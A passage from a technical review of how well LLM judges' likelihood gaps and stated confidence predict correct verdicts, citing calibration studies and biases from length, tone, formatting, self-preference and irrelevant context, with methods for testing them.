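The sign of $d$ determines the answer, and its distance from zero determines how likely that answer is to be right. If a model's likelihood gap reflects something like $d$, it should show four patterns.

As the evidence shifts towards one answer, the model should choose that answer more often, and the signed gap should move the same way. These are the two weaker signatures, and even a crude score could show both. The third is that, among images of equal difficulty (the same $\Delta$), the model should be right more often when the gap is wider. A person's perception of the same image varies from one look to the next, but these models return the same logits every time. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many images for each $\Delta$ that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of the noise.

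The fourth signature, the folded X, is the strictest. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap should widen on right answers and shrink on wrong ones. When the evidence is strong, the model answers wrongly only if noise pushes $d$ across zero, and the noise will seldom push it much further. The table gives the average gaps for noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Weak evidence ($\Delta$ = 0.5) | Strong evidence ($\Delta$ = 2) |
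|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 31% | 2% |
| Average distance of $d$ from zero, right answers | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Average distance of $d$ from zero, wrong answers | 0.64 | 0.37 |

A judge with this pattern would be pleasant to work with, because its few mistakes on easy items would come with narrow gaps.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B (January 2025) showed all four signatures on all three visual tasks. On the contrast task, the strength of the evidence alone predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.864, the gap alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. So the gap reflected more about each image than its designed difficulty. Gemma 3 12B (March 2025) showed the same signatures, except that its gap on wrong answers in the contrast task stayed flat instead of shrinking. Gemma 4 12B (2026) showed the signatures on contrast and shape. Kumaran and colleagues dropped its results on size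 because it was right only 50.9% of the time.

They also tested a reasoning model, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), whose gap normally becomes extreme once it has written out its answer. To avoid this, they cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and had the model answer from what it had so far. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the gaps were still graded enough to show the third and fourth signatures on the contrast task. The same method could work for a reasoning judge, provided that the user can see the reasoning and restart the model partway through it.

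The theory also held on the questions about city populations, including the folded X. Among pairs of cities with similar population ratios, each extra nat of gap multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.36 for Qwen and 1.13 for Gemma 3. But the overall AUROC was only 0.59 for both, so neither model's gap would have helped much in discarding wrong answers.

### Why the strictest signatures disappeared

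Kumaran and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 3 Flash on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with coloured objects. They asked whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether a certain object was present, and blurred the images to make the questions harder. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so there is no longer a scale from "strongly yes" to "strongly no", and the first two signatures cannot be measured.

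The third held up, since adding the gap as a predictor alongside the amount of blur raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 in all four combinations of model and task. For Qwen's counting, the AUROC rose from 0.666 to 0.726. In the statistical models that could be fitted, the gap still helped when the researchers also controlled for features such as crowding and the number of colours in the scene.

The results did not show the folded X. As the images got clearer, the gap widened on right answers but stayed about flat on wrong ones, except in Qwen's counting, where it widened a little on wrong answers too. The models may have relied on irrelevant features, ignored relevant ones or weighed the evidence badly. Or blur may be a poor measure of how much evidence the models had, in which case the theory doesn't predict a folded X here. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the data can't distinguish between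 these explanations, which seems right.

Preference judgments are much more like CLEVR than like the noise patches. Nobody can measure in units how strongly the evidence favours one reply to a customer over another, and length and other irrelevant features may well affect a judge's verdict. So we can realistically hope only for the third signature from a preference judge, which is that among pairs of similar difficulty, verdicts with wider gaps are more often right. We have no good reason to expect narrow gaps when it gets easy pairs wrong.

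Even when a gap has all four signatures, the accuracy it corresponds to might differ between sets of items. Kumaran and colleagues point out that their tests cannot show whether a given gap corresponds to the same accuracy when the evidence becomes less reliable. If it doesn't, a gap of 3 nats could mean 95% accuracy on clean items and much less on messy ones, even if the gap still ranked items well within each set.

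### What preference judges show

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) ran an early test on preferences in *Trust or Escalate*. They used the probability of the judge's verdict as the judge's confidence, and compared the verdicts with the majority of human annotators on AlpacaEval, which contains answers to open-ended instructions, and TL;DR, which contains summaries. Badshah and colleagues repeated the test with newer open models on 2,000 pairs each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The first three rows of the table come from Jung and colleagues and the rest from Badshah and colleagues. All the figures use one order of the answers, without averaging.

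| Judge | Released | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 0.58 and 0.65 | 0.29 and 0.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 0.64 and 0.73 | 0.22 and 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | December 2023 | 0.46 and 0.61 | 0.37 and 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | September 2024 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
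| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.20 |

Nearly all of these gaps help distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, but most are badly overconfident. The only uninformative gap is Mistral 7B's on AlpacaEval, where an AUROC of 0.457 means that wrong verdicts tended to come with slightly more confidence than right ones. Its accuracy there was 62%, so it chose the better answer more often than chance, but its confidence didn't help identify its errors. GPT-4 Turbo was right 72% of the time on the same data, with an ECE of 0.217. Jung and colleagues note that this model agrees with the human majority about as well as an average annotator does, so human-level accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence.

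An AUROC of about 0.7 is useful. Badshah and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the accuracy of the verdicts kept, averaged over all possible confidence cutoffs. If confidence were uninformative, this area would equal the judge's overall accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B had an accuracy of 73.1% on MT-Bench and an area of 0.824, so keeping only confident verdicts raised accuracy by about nine points on average, though many confident verdicts were still wrong.

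Averaging over both orders of the answers raised AUROC and lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark. The gain in AUROC ranged from 0.001 to 0.073, with a median of 0.02, and was largest for Qwen2.5 14B and close to zero for Llama 3.1 70B. ECE improved more, for instance from 0.239 to 0.143 for Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench. Some of that improvement is mechanical, because averaging two readings that disagree lowers confidence, and these judges were overconfident.

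Results were worse on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B were right about 60% of the time, with single-order AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.58 and ECEs of 0.34 and 0.37. Averaging over both orders raised the AUROCs only to 0.58 and 0.60. When a model can barely identify the right answer, its likelihood gap can't be expected to identify its errors. The gap will therefore probably be least useful as a warning when comparisons are too hard for the judge, which is when users most need one.

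Jung and colleagues improved judges' confidence estimates with a method called Simulated Annotators. They prompt the judge about the same pair five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's choices, and average the probabilities. On AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.632.

Jung and colleagues also tried examples with random labels, and the results cast doubt on how much of this gain comes from imitating people. On AlpacaEval, random labels gave GPT-4 Turbo an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705, which is most of the gain. On TL;DR, they gave most of the improvement in ECE but almost none of the small improvement in AUROC. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking several times with different prompts, which requires extra calls but no record of individual annotators.

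When Badshah and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, it ranked verdicts less well than the plain single-order probability, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69 against 0.66 to 0.74. This is probably because they counted the five verdicts, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged five probabilities. Five votes can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so many pairs get the same score.

Counting five ordinary sampled verdicts as a measure of confidence gave an AUROC at or below 0.5 in five of six cases, even though the majority verdict was more accurate than the order-averaged one. This is hard to reconcile with the same judges' token probabilities, which did carry information. Five verdicts are a poor measure of confidence, but this doesn't show that repeated verdicts are useless.

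All the judges in the table are at least two years old. Kumaran and colleagues tested a model from 2026, Gemma 4 12B, but on noise patches and shapes. The model's likelihood gap had an AUROC of 0.958 for contrast and 0.815 for shape.

The experiment that paired the cheap judge JEV with GPT-6 Astra gives some indirect evidence on preferences. Sending JEV's doubtful pairs to GPT-6 Astra produced higher accuracy than using GPT-6 Astra, the stronger judge, alone. If JEV's confidence had been uninformative, the combined accuracy should have fallen between those of the two judges. The lead was only about 14 pairs, but it suggests that JEV was keeping the pairs it could judge correctly. Newer judges are surely more accurate than those in the table, but whether their gaps rank verdicts any better has to be tested for each one, especially since reasoning can push the gap to its limit before it is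 measured.

### Asking the judge for a number

Researchers can also skip the logits and ask the judge how sure it is, which they call verbalized confidence. Badshah and colleagues added a sentence to the judge's prompt to request a score from 0 (a total guess) to 1 (absolute certainty).

The judges stated about as much confidence in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50 in every case. Their stated confidence still had a lower ECE than the single-order token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, and for Llama 3.1 70B on RewardBench its ECE was just 0.059.

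The two results are compatible. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always gives its confidence as 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well confidence makes that distinction. For Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench, the area was 0.737 with stated confidence, against an overall accuracy of 0.731, so discarding the verdicts with low stated confidence would have removed nearly the same share of the right verdicts as of the wrong ones. Anyone choosing between confidence measures by ECE would have picked the wrong one in most of these cases.

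*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compares the two kinds of confidence on 490 pairs of answers and recommends the stated kind. The table shows its results, with the pairs sorted by the probability given to answer A.

| Range of P(A) | Stated: average P(A) | Stated: A was better | Token: average P(A) | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
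| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average error over the five rows is 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. This average understates the error of the token probabilities because it weights every row equally, while most of them lay below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37.

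The token probabilities were still somewhat informative, because the judge's most confident verdicts were its most accurate. It was right 61% of the time in the bottom row, where it picked A, and 69% in the top row, where it picked B, compared with only 43% and 36% in the two rows next to the middle. Even so, a token probability of 98% corresponded to an accuracy of only about 61%. The stated probabilities did better here as well. Their verdicts were right 88% and 76% of the time at the two extremes, and 59% and 46% in the rows next to the middle.

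The two studies agree that the judge's stated number is better calibrated than the token probability, but they differ on whether the stated number can identify errors. The main reason is probably that they asked the judge different questions. Badshah and colleagues had the judge pick a winner and rate its own certainty in the same reply, and a judge that has just picked a winner is probably less likely to express doubt. The other study asked the judge for the probability that A is better than B, so the number itself gave the verdict. The judge couldn't attach the same high number to every verdict, because always answering 0.8 would mean choosing A every time.

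The judges also differed. Badshah and colleagues used open models from 2024, while most experiments in the other study used GPT-5. The appendix with the table doesn't name its judge, which may not have been GPT-5, because OpenAI's reasoning models don't return log-probabilities while reasoning. Capability alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to state its confidence as a single number, the AUROC was 0.55 on both datasets, compared with 0.64 and 0.73 for its token probabilities.

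The best policy is to ask the model directly for the probability, with the answers in both orders, and to record the token gap where the interface allows it. Both measures should then go through the same test. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that the two signals influence a model's behaviour independently, so one may reveal errors that the other doesn't.

### Margins from reward models

Developers who train chatbots often use a reward model in place of a judge. It reads one prompt and one answer and returns a single score, $r$. Its training data are pairs in which people preferred one answer, and the standard method adjusts the model to make the following probability as high as possible for the preferred one:

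$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function from the first section, with the difference in scores in place of the likelihood gap. The score margin is therefore already in nats, and training pushes it towards the log-odds that a person would prefer A. Converting this margin to a probability is better justified than converting the likelihood gap of a general chat model, which isn't trained to match those log-odds. This applies only to pairs like those in the training data, and even on those, a large model can become overconfident if it has seen the same pairs many times.

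The closest evidence comes from Skywork-Critic 8B (September 2024), a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on preference pairs to name the better answer, so it has a verdict token like an ordinary judge. Badshah and colleagues tested it on the same three benchmarks. Its single-order AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 and its ECE from 0.06 to 0.18, about the same as for Qwen2.5 32B, a general model four times its size. Its best figures were on RewardBench. On Chatbot Arena, which consists of ordinary users' votes, it was right 76% of the time with an ECE of 0.175. Training on preference pairs seems to have made a small model's gap a good indicator of whether its verdict is right, without removing the overconfidence.

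Averaging over both orders reduced the model's ECE on all three benchmarks but slightly lowered its AUROC on two of them, so the case for asking twice is weaker here. Asking the model for a confidence score worked no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on every benchmark. The ECEs of 0.271, 0.384 and 0.259 are what one would get if every score were 0.5. The model had been trained to produce one letter, so it probably no longer produced numbers, and the software seems to have filled in 0.5 as a default.

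An ordinary judge that grades each answer separately, say from 0 to 100, also produces a margin, but this margin is much worse at predicting whether the judge picked correctly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades in the experiment with 5,000 prompts. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same grade about two thirds of the time, and when it graded four answers, at least two almost always tied for the top grade. The margin between the two highest-graded answers had a correlation of just 0.06 with whether the judge had picked correctly.

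When GPT-5 saw both answers side by side, it chose one in 98% of the tied pairs whose reference scores differed, and it was right in 78.5% of those. A margin of zero between grades mostly reflects rounding rather than a lack of preference. A reward model avoids most ties because it returns a decimal number.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

An AUROC of 0.74 may only reflect larger gaps on easy questions than on hard ones, rather than a difference between right and wrong verdicts on the same question. Suppose a judge reasons its way to a verdict ten times on each of two answer pairs. On the easy pair, its gap is 8 nats every time and it is right nine times. On the hard pair, its gap is 3 nats every time and it is right five times. The AUROC across all 20 verdicts is 0.74, as good as most of the results above. But within each pair, all ten gaps are the same, so they can't be used to tell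 which verdicts are right.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured both kinds of signal on the same answers. Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024) answered 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark 64 times each. It wrote out its reasoning before choosing one of four letters. The margin was the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the next most likely letter.

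Across all questions, 82.0% of the right answers had a margin above 10 nats, compared with 76.2% of the wrong ones. The difference of 5.9 points is small, but its 95% confidence interval (1.6 to 9.9) excludes zero. Bahuguna then made the same comparison within each of the 186 questions that had at least one right and one wrong answer. There, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 2.2, so right answers exceeded 10 nats slightly less often than wrong ones. The margin therefore helped a little in predicting which questions the model would get right, but had no detectable value for choosing between its conflicting answers to the same question.

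The likely reason is that the model's reasoning has already settled on an answer by the time it writes the letter, which makes the gap hard to interpret for any reasoning judge. The gap is as large after faulty reasoning as after sound reasoning. Even when the model's answer differed from its own most common one, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. Bahuguna set the thresholds for this finding in advance and confirmed it on 69 questions not used in the earlier analysis.

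This result comes from one small model on one benchmark, and other measures of confidence can do better. Bahuguna credits the distinction to Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that every measure they tried carried some signal within questions. Bahuguna also cites an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut models' reasoning short and had them write the rest again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the models returned to their original answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The useful information may be in how robust the reasoning is, which a probability read at the end would not measure.

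Badshah and colleagues and Jung and colleagues gave each pair a single confidence score, so their AUROCs describe differences between pairs, which are what matter for cleaning a set of labels. If the judge does badly on hard pairs and the gap identifies them, dropping those pairs will improve the labels, whether or not the judge can detect its individual mistakes. But the remaining set will contain fewer hard pairs.

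If someone runs a judge several times on the same pair and trusts the run with the widest gap, they need the gap for that pair to be wider, on average, when the judge agrees with the human label than when it doesn't. To test this, one can take the pairs on which the runs disagree, subtract the average gap of the wrong runs from that of the right runs for each pair, and average the differences across pairs. If the result is close to zero, a plain vote will do as well as a vote weighted by confidence.

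The same confusion affects judges that grade answers one at a time, and *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures the effect. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's grades and 81% of that in the reference scores, so most of the agreement was about which prompts get good answers. GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

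Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, showed the same drop.

| Judge | Released | Correlation over everything | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The judges were compared against scores that came with the dataset, not people's direct votes, so their ranking deserves some caution. The newest judge was the best by a wide margin, but it too matched the scores better across the whole dataset than among answers to the same prompt. A judge that compares two answers side by side avoids this problem because both answers share the prompt, but the size of its likelihood gap still reflects both how hard the pair is and how likely the verdict is to be right.

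## Large gaps caused by length, style and irrelevant details

When two answers are hard to compare, the gap tends to be narrow, which gives the user some warning. The user gets no such warning when a judge responds strongly to something irrelevant to quality, such as length, because the gap is then wide every time the user asks. It can also favour the worse answer.

Averaging over both orders doesn't fix this. Suppose that a gap is the sum of three parts:

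$$g = \text{quality} + \text{irrelevant feature} \pm \text{position}$$

Averaging the gap over both orders of the answers cancels the effect of position, because swapping the answers reverses its sign. It doesn't remove the effect of length, which favors the longer answer in both orders. Suppose quality alone would put the shorter answer ahead by 1 nat, but the judge adds 4 nats to the longer answer for its length and 1 nat to whichever answer comes first. The longer answer then leads by 4 nats when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second. The average is 3 nats, which corresponds to about 95% confidence in the worse answer.

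### Fifty judges on misleading pairs

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested this with 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs with human labels. In each adversarial pair, the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time when each pair was shown in one order, and 45.6% when both orders were averaged. Agreement fell because position bias had been partly masking the length bias. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on these pairs. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

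Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested whether users could decide which verdicts to keep by looking at the verdict margin. The accuracy of the kept verdicts, averaged over all cutoffs, was 0.431, which they describe as below chance. That slightly overstates the problem, because an uninformative margin would give the judges' overall accuracy, which was 0.46 to 0.48, rather than 0.5. The margin was still close to useless, and the most confident verdicts were if anything slightly less accurate than the rest.

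They then left the judges unchanged and trained probes, small classifiers that predict the human label from the numbers inside the network as it processes the two answers. One probe uses a single number from each layer, roughly the verdict the judge would give if it stopped at that layer, and reached 75.8% on pairs it had not seen in training. A second probe uses a fuller summary of the internal state and reached 84.6%.

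Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the probes had only learned to pick the shorter answer by removing everything that nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could predict. The second probe still scored 68.6%, against 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. It kept more than half of its lead over chance, though it may still rely on surface features outside the nine. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2%.

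These results show that information about the better answer can be decoded from the judge's internal state. They don't show that the judge used this information, or that it "knew" the right answer and said something else. The internal state contains many kinds of information about the two answers, and a classifier trained on human labels can find a combination that the judge never uses. Mukherjee and Sitaram, who are careful about this distinction, also edited the internal states of 41 judges and found that doing so could change the verdict. This shows that the internal states influence the verdict, but not that the verdict depends on the particular pattern the classifier found.

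In one edit, they found and removed a direction in each judge's internal state that represents length. This eliminated the bias towards longer answers but didn't change agreement with the human labels. That is a reason to doubt that the judges had a correct preference hidden only by length bias, since one would then expect agreement to rise.

### A diagnostic based on length alone

Before training a probe, Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend checking how well length alone predicts the human labels. They train a classifier on only the answers' lengths and measure its accuracy on pairs left out of its training. An accuracy near 0.5 means length doesn't predict which answer people preferred. The table gives their averages over the 50 judges, using the simpler probe. The last column is the accuracy of the verdicts kept by margin, averaged over all cutoffs.

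| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, orders averaged | Probe | Verdicts kept by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.744 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.431 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.876 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.780 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.667 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.567 |
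| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.677 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.622 |

The probe improves more on the judge's single-order verdict when length predicts the labels better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. The probe did not beat the order-averaged verdict, which needs no labels, on JudgeBench or HH-RLHF, and beat it by only about one point on Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF. It also gave no advantage on two sets where judges graded one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when length alone scores at least 0.75, but this threshold is based on eight benchmarks and needs rechecking on other data.

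The last column gives more support to the likelihood gap, because on every benchmark except LLMBar, the verdicts kept by margin were more accurate than the judges' verdicts overall. Researchers built LLMBar to mislead judges, whereas ordinary data will usually contain both misleading and straightforward pairs. In the paper, selecting by the probe's confidence on LLMBar gave a score 0.39 higher than selecting by the verdict margin, but the table shows that about 0.30 of that difference came from the probe being more accurate in the first place.

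A high score for length alone doesn't show that length is misleading the judge. On the easy RewardBench pairs, length predicted the labels almost as well as on LLMBar, yet the judges were right 81.5% of the time, presumably because the features they favoured mostly pointed to the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests whether length misleads the judge by taking its accuracy when the longer answer is right and subtracting its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A judge that scores 90% in the first case and 50% in the second has a serious length bias, even if its overall accuracy looks respectable because the longer answer is right in most pairs.

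A probe is also inconvenient, because it needs human labels from the same kind of data and access to the model's internals, which most commercial judges don't provide. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy by 29 points when they applied it to RewardBench 2. A simpler alternative is to tell the judge to ignore length and position. In a comparison of six judges on four benchmarks, this instruction raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 61.7%, while a probe trained on 256 labels reached 68.2%.

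### Which cues overturn confident verdicts

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges than those behind the LLMBar result, changing one feature of a pair of answers at a time. Of its fifteen judges, seven were ordinary language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight were typed decision models such as Jev, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, so their confidence is easy to read.

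For most of the features, including the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer the worse answer, and a famous model's name attached to the worse answer, a wide gap did make a reversal less likely. Such changes reversed 30% of the verdicts to which a decision model had originally given less than 60%, but 3% of those to which it had given more than 90%. Two changes to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts: rewriting it in an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful) and adding an invented citation. The table shows the median share of verdicts for the better answer before and after each change, with padding for comparison.

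| Change to the better answer | Decision models | Language models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 99% → 42% | 97% → 30% |
| Invented citation | 66% → 41% | 67% → 31% |
| Padding | 99% → 94% | 97% → 85% |

Some of these reversals may be reasonable. In the tone test, both answers in each pair were correct and one was better because it was clearer, so the reversals may partly reflect the fact that an emotional rewrite can easily make an answer less clear. Distrusting an invented citation may even be desirable. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Still, it is hard to see how a fearful tone could justify so many reversals, and a user who looked only at the original confidence would have had no warning of them.

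The direction of a bias can also change between generations of judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) favoured padded answers, so padding the better answer raised the judge's accuracy from 86% to 95%. The 2026 language models penalise padding. Subtracting from the gap to correct for an assumed bias towards long answers could therefore make a newer judge's errors worse.

Across the eight decision models, neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor a related measure of error was consistently related to bias, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. This makes sense because calibration describes average accuracy on a set of pairs, so if few of those pairs contain an emotional answer, a judge can misjudge all of them and barely change the average.

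Formatting is another likely cause of misplaced confidence. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges preferred an answer in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time. A judge's explanation may not reveal such a cause. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as dating from 2025 or 1950. Judges favoured those labelled 2025, but their explanations cited clarity or completeness.

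### Familiar text and a model's own text

A judge may also favour text that it finds predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so predictable text has low perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with the likelihood gap when judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, with one answer in English and the other in another language. The gap tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity (correlation about −0.3 to −0.4).

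A correlation of that size means perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the gap. Some of this relationship could be legitimate, since a model that has learned the right answer will also assign it a lower perplexity. One judge, M-Prometheus 14B, also showed a bias that perplexity didn't explain. It favoured an English answer over a Chinese one even when their perplexities were equal, although its prompt had told it to disregard language.

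If judges favour familiar text, they should favour their own writing most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Of the 20 models tested in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the strongest biases towards its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own.

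Familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that a judge found highly predictable, and self-preference remained, clearly on a coding benchmark and barely on a medical one. It was stronger when the judge recognised the text as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for text quality and each judge's strictness. But judges scored the same text differently when told who had written it. The practical advice is to remove author names and to measure whether each judge favours or disfavours its own text, instead of assuming a direction.

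### Irrelevant details in moral judgments

The same problem affects value judgments, where the cue can be an event before the dilemma. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. They selected ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative passages from a research database of short emotional stories, and reworded them to address the reader as "you". The passages describe events such as a quiet breakfast or an encounter with a smelly drunk man at a train station. Each passage came before an unrelated moral choice.

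In the clearest scenarios, one action was plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Shaw and colleagues calculated the probability of the action that follows the moral rule, counting only the two options and averaging over both orders of the options. The last column shows the change between the first and third columns, converted to nats.

| Model | No passage | Neutral passage | Negative passage | Change in nats |
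|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% | −1.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B alone. A neutral passage also caused about two thirds of that model's drop, so most of the drop seems to come from adding any text at all. Qwen3 4B is better evidence for an effect of mood, because negative passages caused a 12-point drop and neutral ones caused no drop.

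GPT-4.1 lost only one percentage point, but it started so close to 100% that its odds on the right action fell by a factor of about seven, much the same as for Qwen3 4B. These are averages over hundreds of scenarios, so they don't show whether every gap shrank a little or a few shrank a lot. Either way, GPT-4.1 would still have chosen the right action almost every time, but someone who used its gaps to measure moral certainty would have got noticeably different numbers.

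The passages also changed how models judged other people. Qwen3 4B's average probability that an everyday action was wrong rose from 12% to 33% with a negative passage and to 17% with a neutral one. The passage's mood had no such effect on GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context helped Qwen3 4B but not Llama or Gemma. Letting Qwen3 4B reason first also helped. On 50 of the clear scenarios, a negative passage lowered its probability of the right action by 7 points without reasoning and by about 1 point with it.

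Some details ought to affect a model's judgment, so not every shift of this kind is a fault. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details that affect people's moral judgments, such as making the hostages in a kidnapping members of "your family". Across 22 models, most of these changes made breaking the moral rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Models that had kept to the rule most firmly in the original scenarios shifted about as much as the others, so a strong initial preference didn't mean a model would hold to it when the context changed.

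### Changing one feature at a time

The direct way to find out whether an irrelevant feature is driving the gap is to change only that feature and measure the gap again. This needs no human labels, because it compares the judge with itself. For length, one would pad answer 1 and measure the order-averaged gap in its favour, $g_1$, then pad answer 2 instead and measure the gap in favour of answer 1 again, $g_2$. If padding adds a fixed number of nats to whichever answer has it, then

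$$\text{effect of padding} = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}, \qquad \text{preference without it} = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2}$$

Suppose answer 1 leads by 4 nats when it has the padding and trails by 1 nat when answer 2 has it instead. Then the padding adds 2.5 nats, and the underlying preference for answer 1 is 1.5 nats. If this judge gives a padded answer a 2-nat lead, the padding alone could explain it. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) uses similar arithmetic on four versions of each prompt to separate a model's preference for a word, such as "Waterfall" over "Agile", from the effect of the instructions around it.

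Changing both answers in turn matters because a bias may show up on only one side. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the worse answer an emotional tone, almost nothing changed, since the judges already preferred the other answer. When they added the invented citation to the worse answer, the decision models' median accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. That rise came only from the judges avoiding the citation, so a test that changed only the worse answer would have made them look better at judging answers than they were.

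Some verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated, so the original prompt should go to the judge twice. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change with the cue. If 26% change with the cue and 10% change anyway, the cue accounts for about 16 points. The correction matters because Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts on one set of pairs when the prompt stayed the same. Recording the gaps as well as the verdicts is also useful, because a gap can shift while the verdict stays the same. With an emotional tone or a citation, the typical decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts.

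The test also needs a change that should move the gap, because otherwise a judge that ignores the answers would pass. Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better answer, and the typical 2026 language model reversed its verdict 93% of the time.

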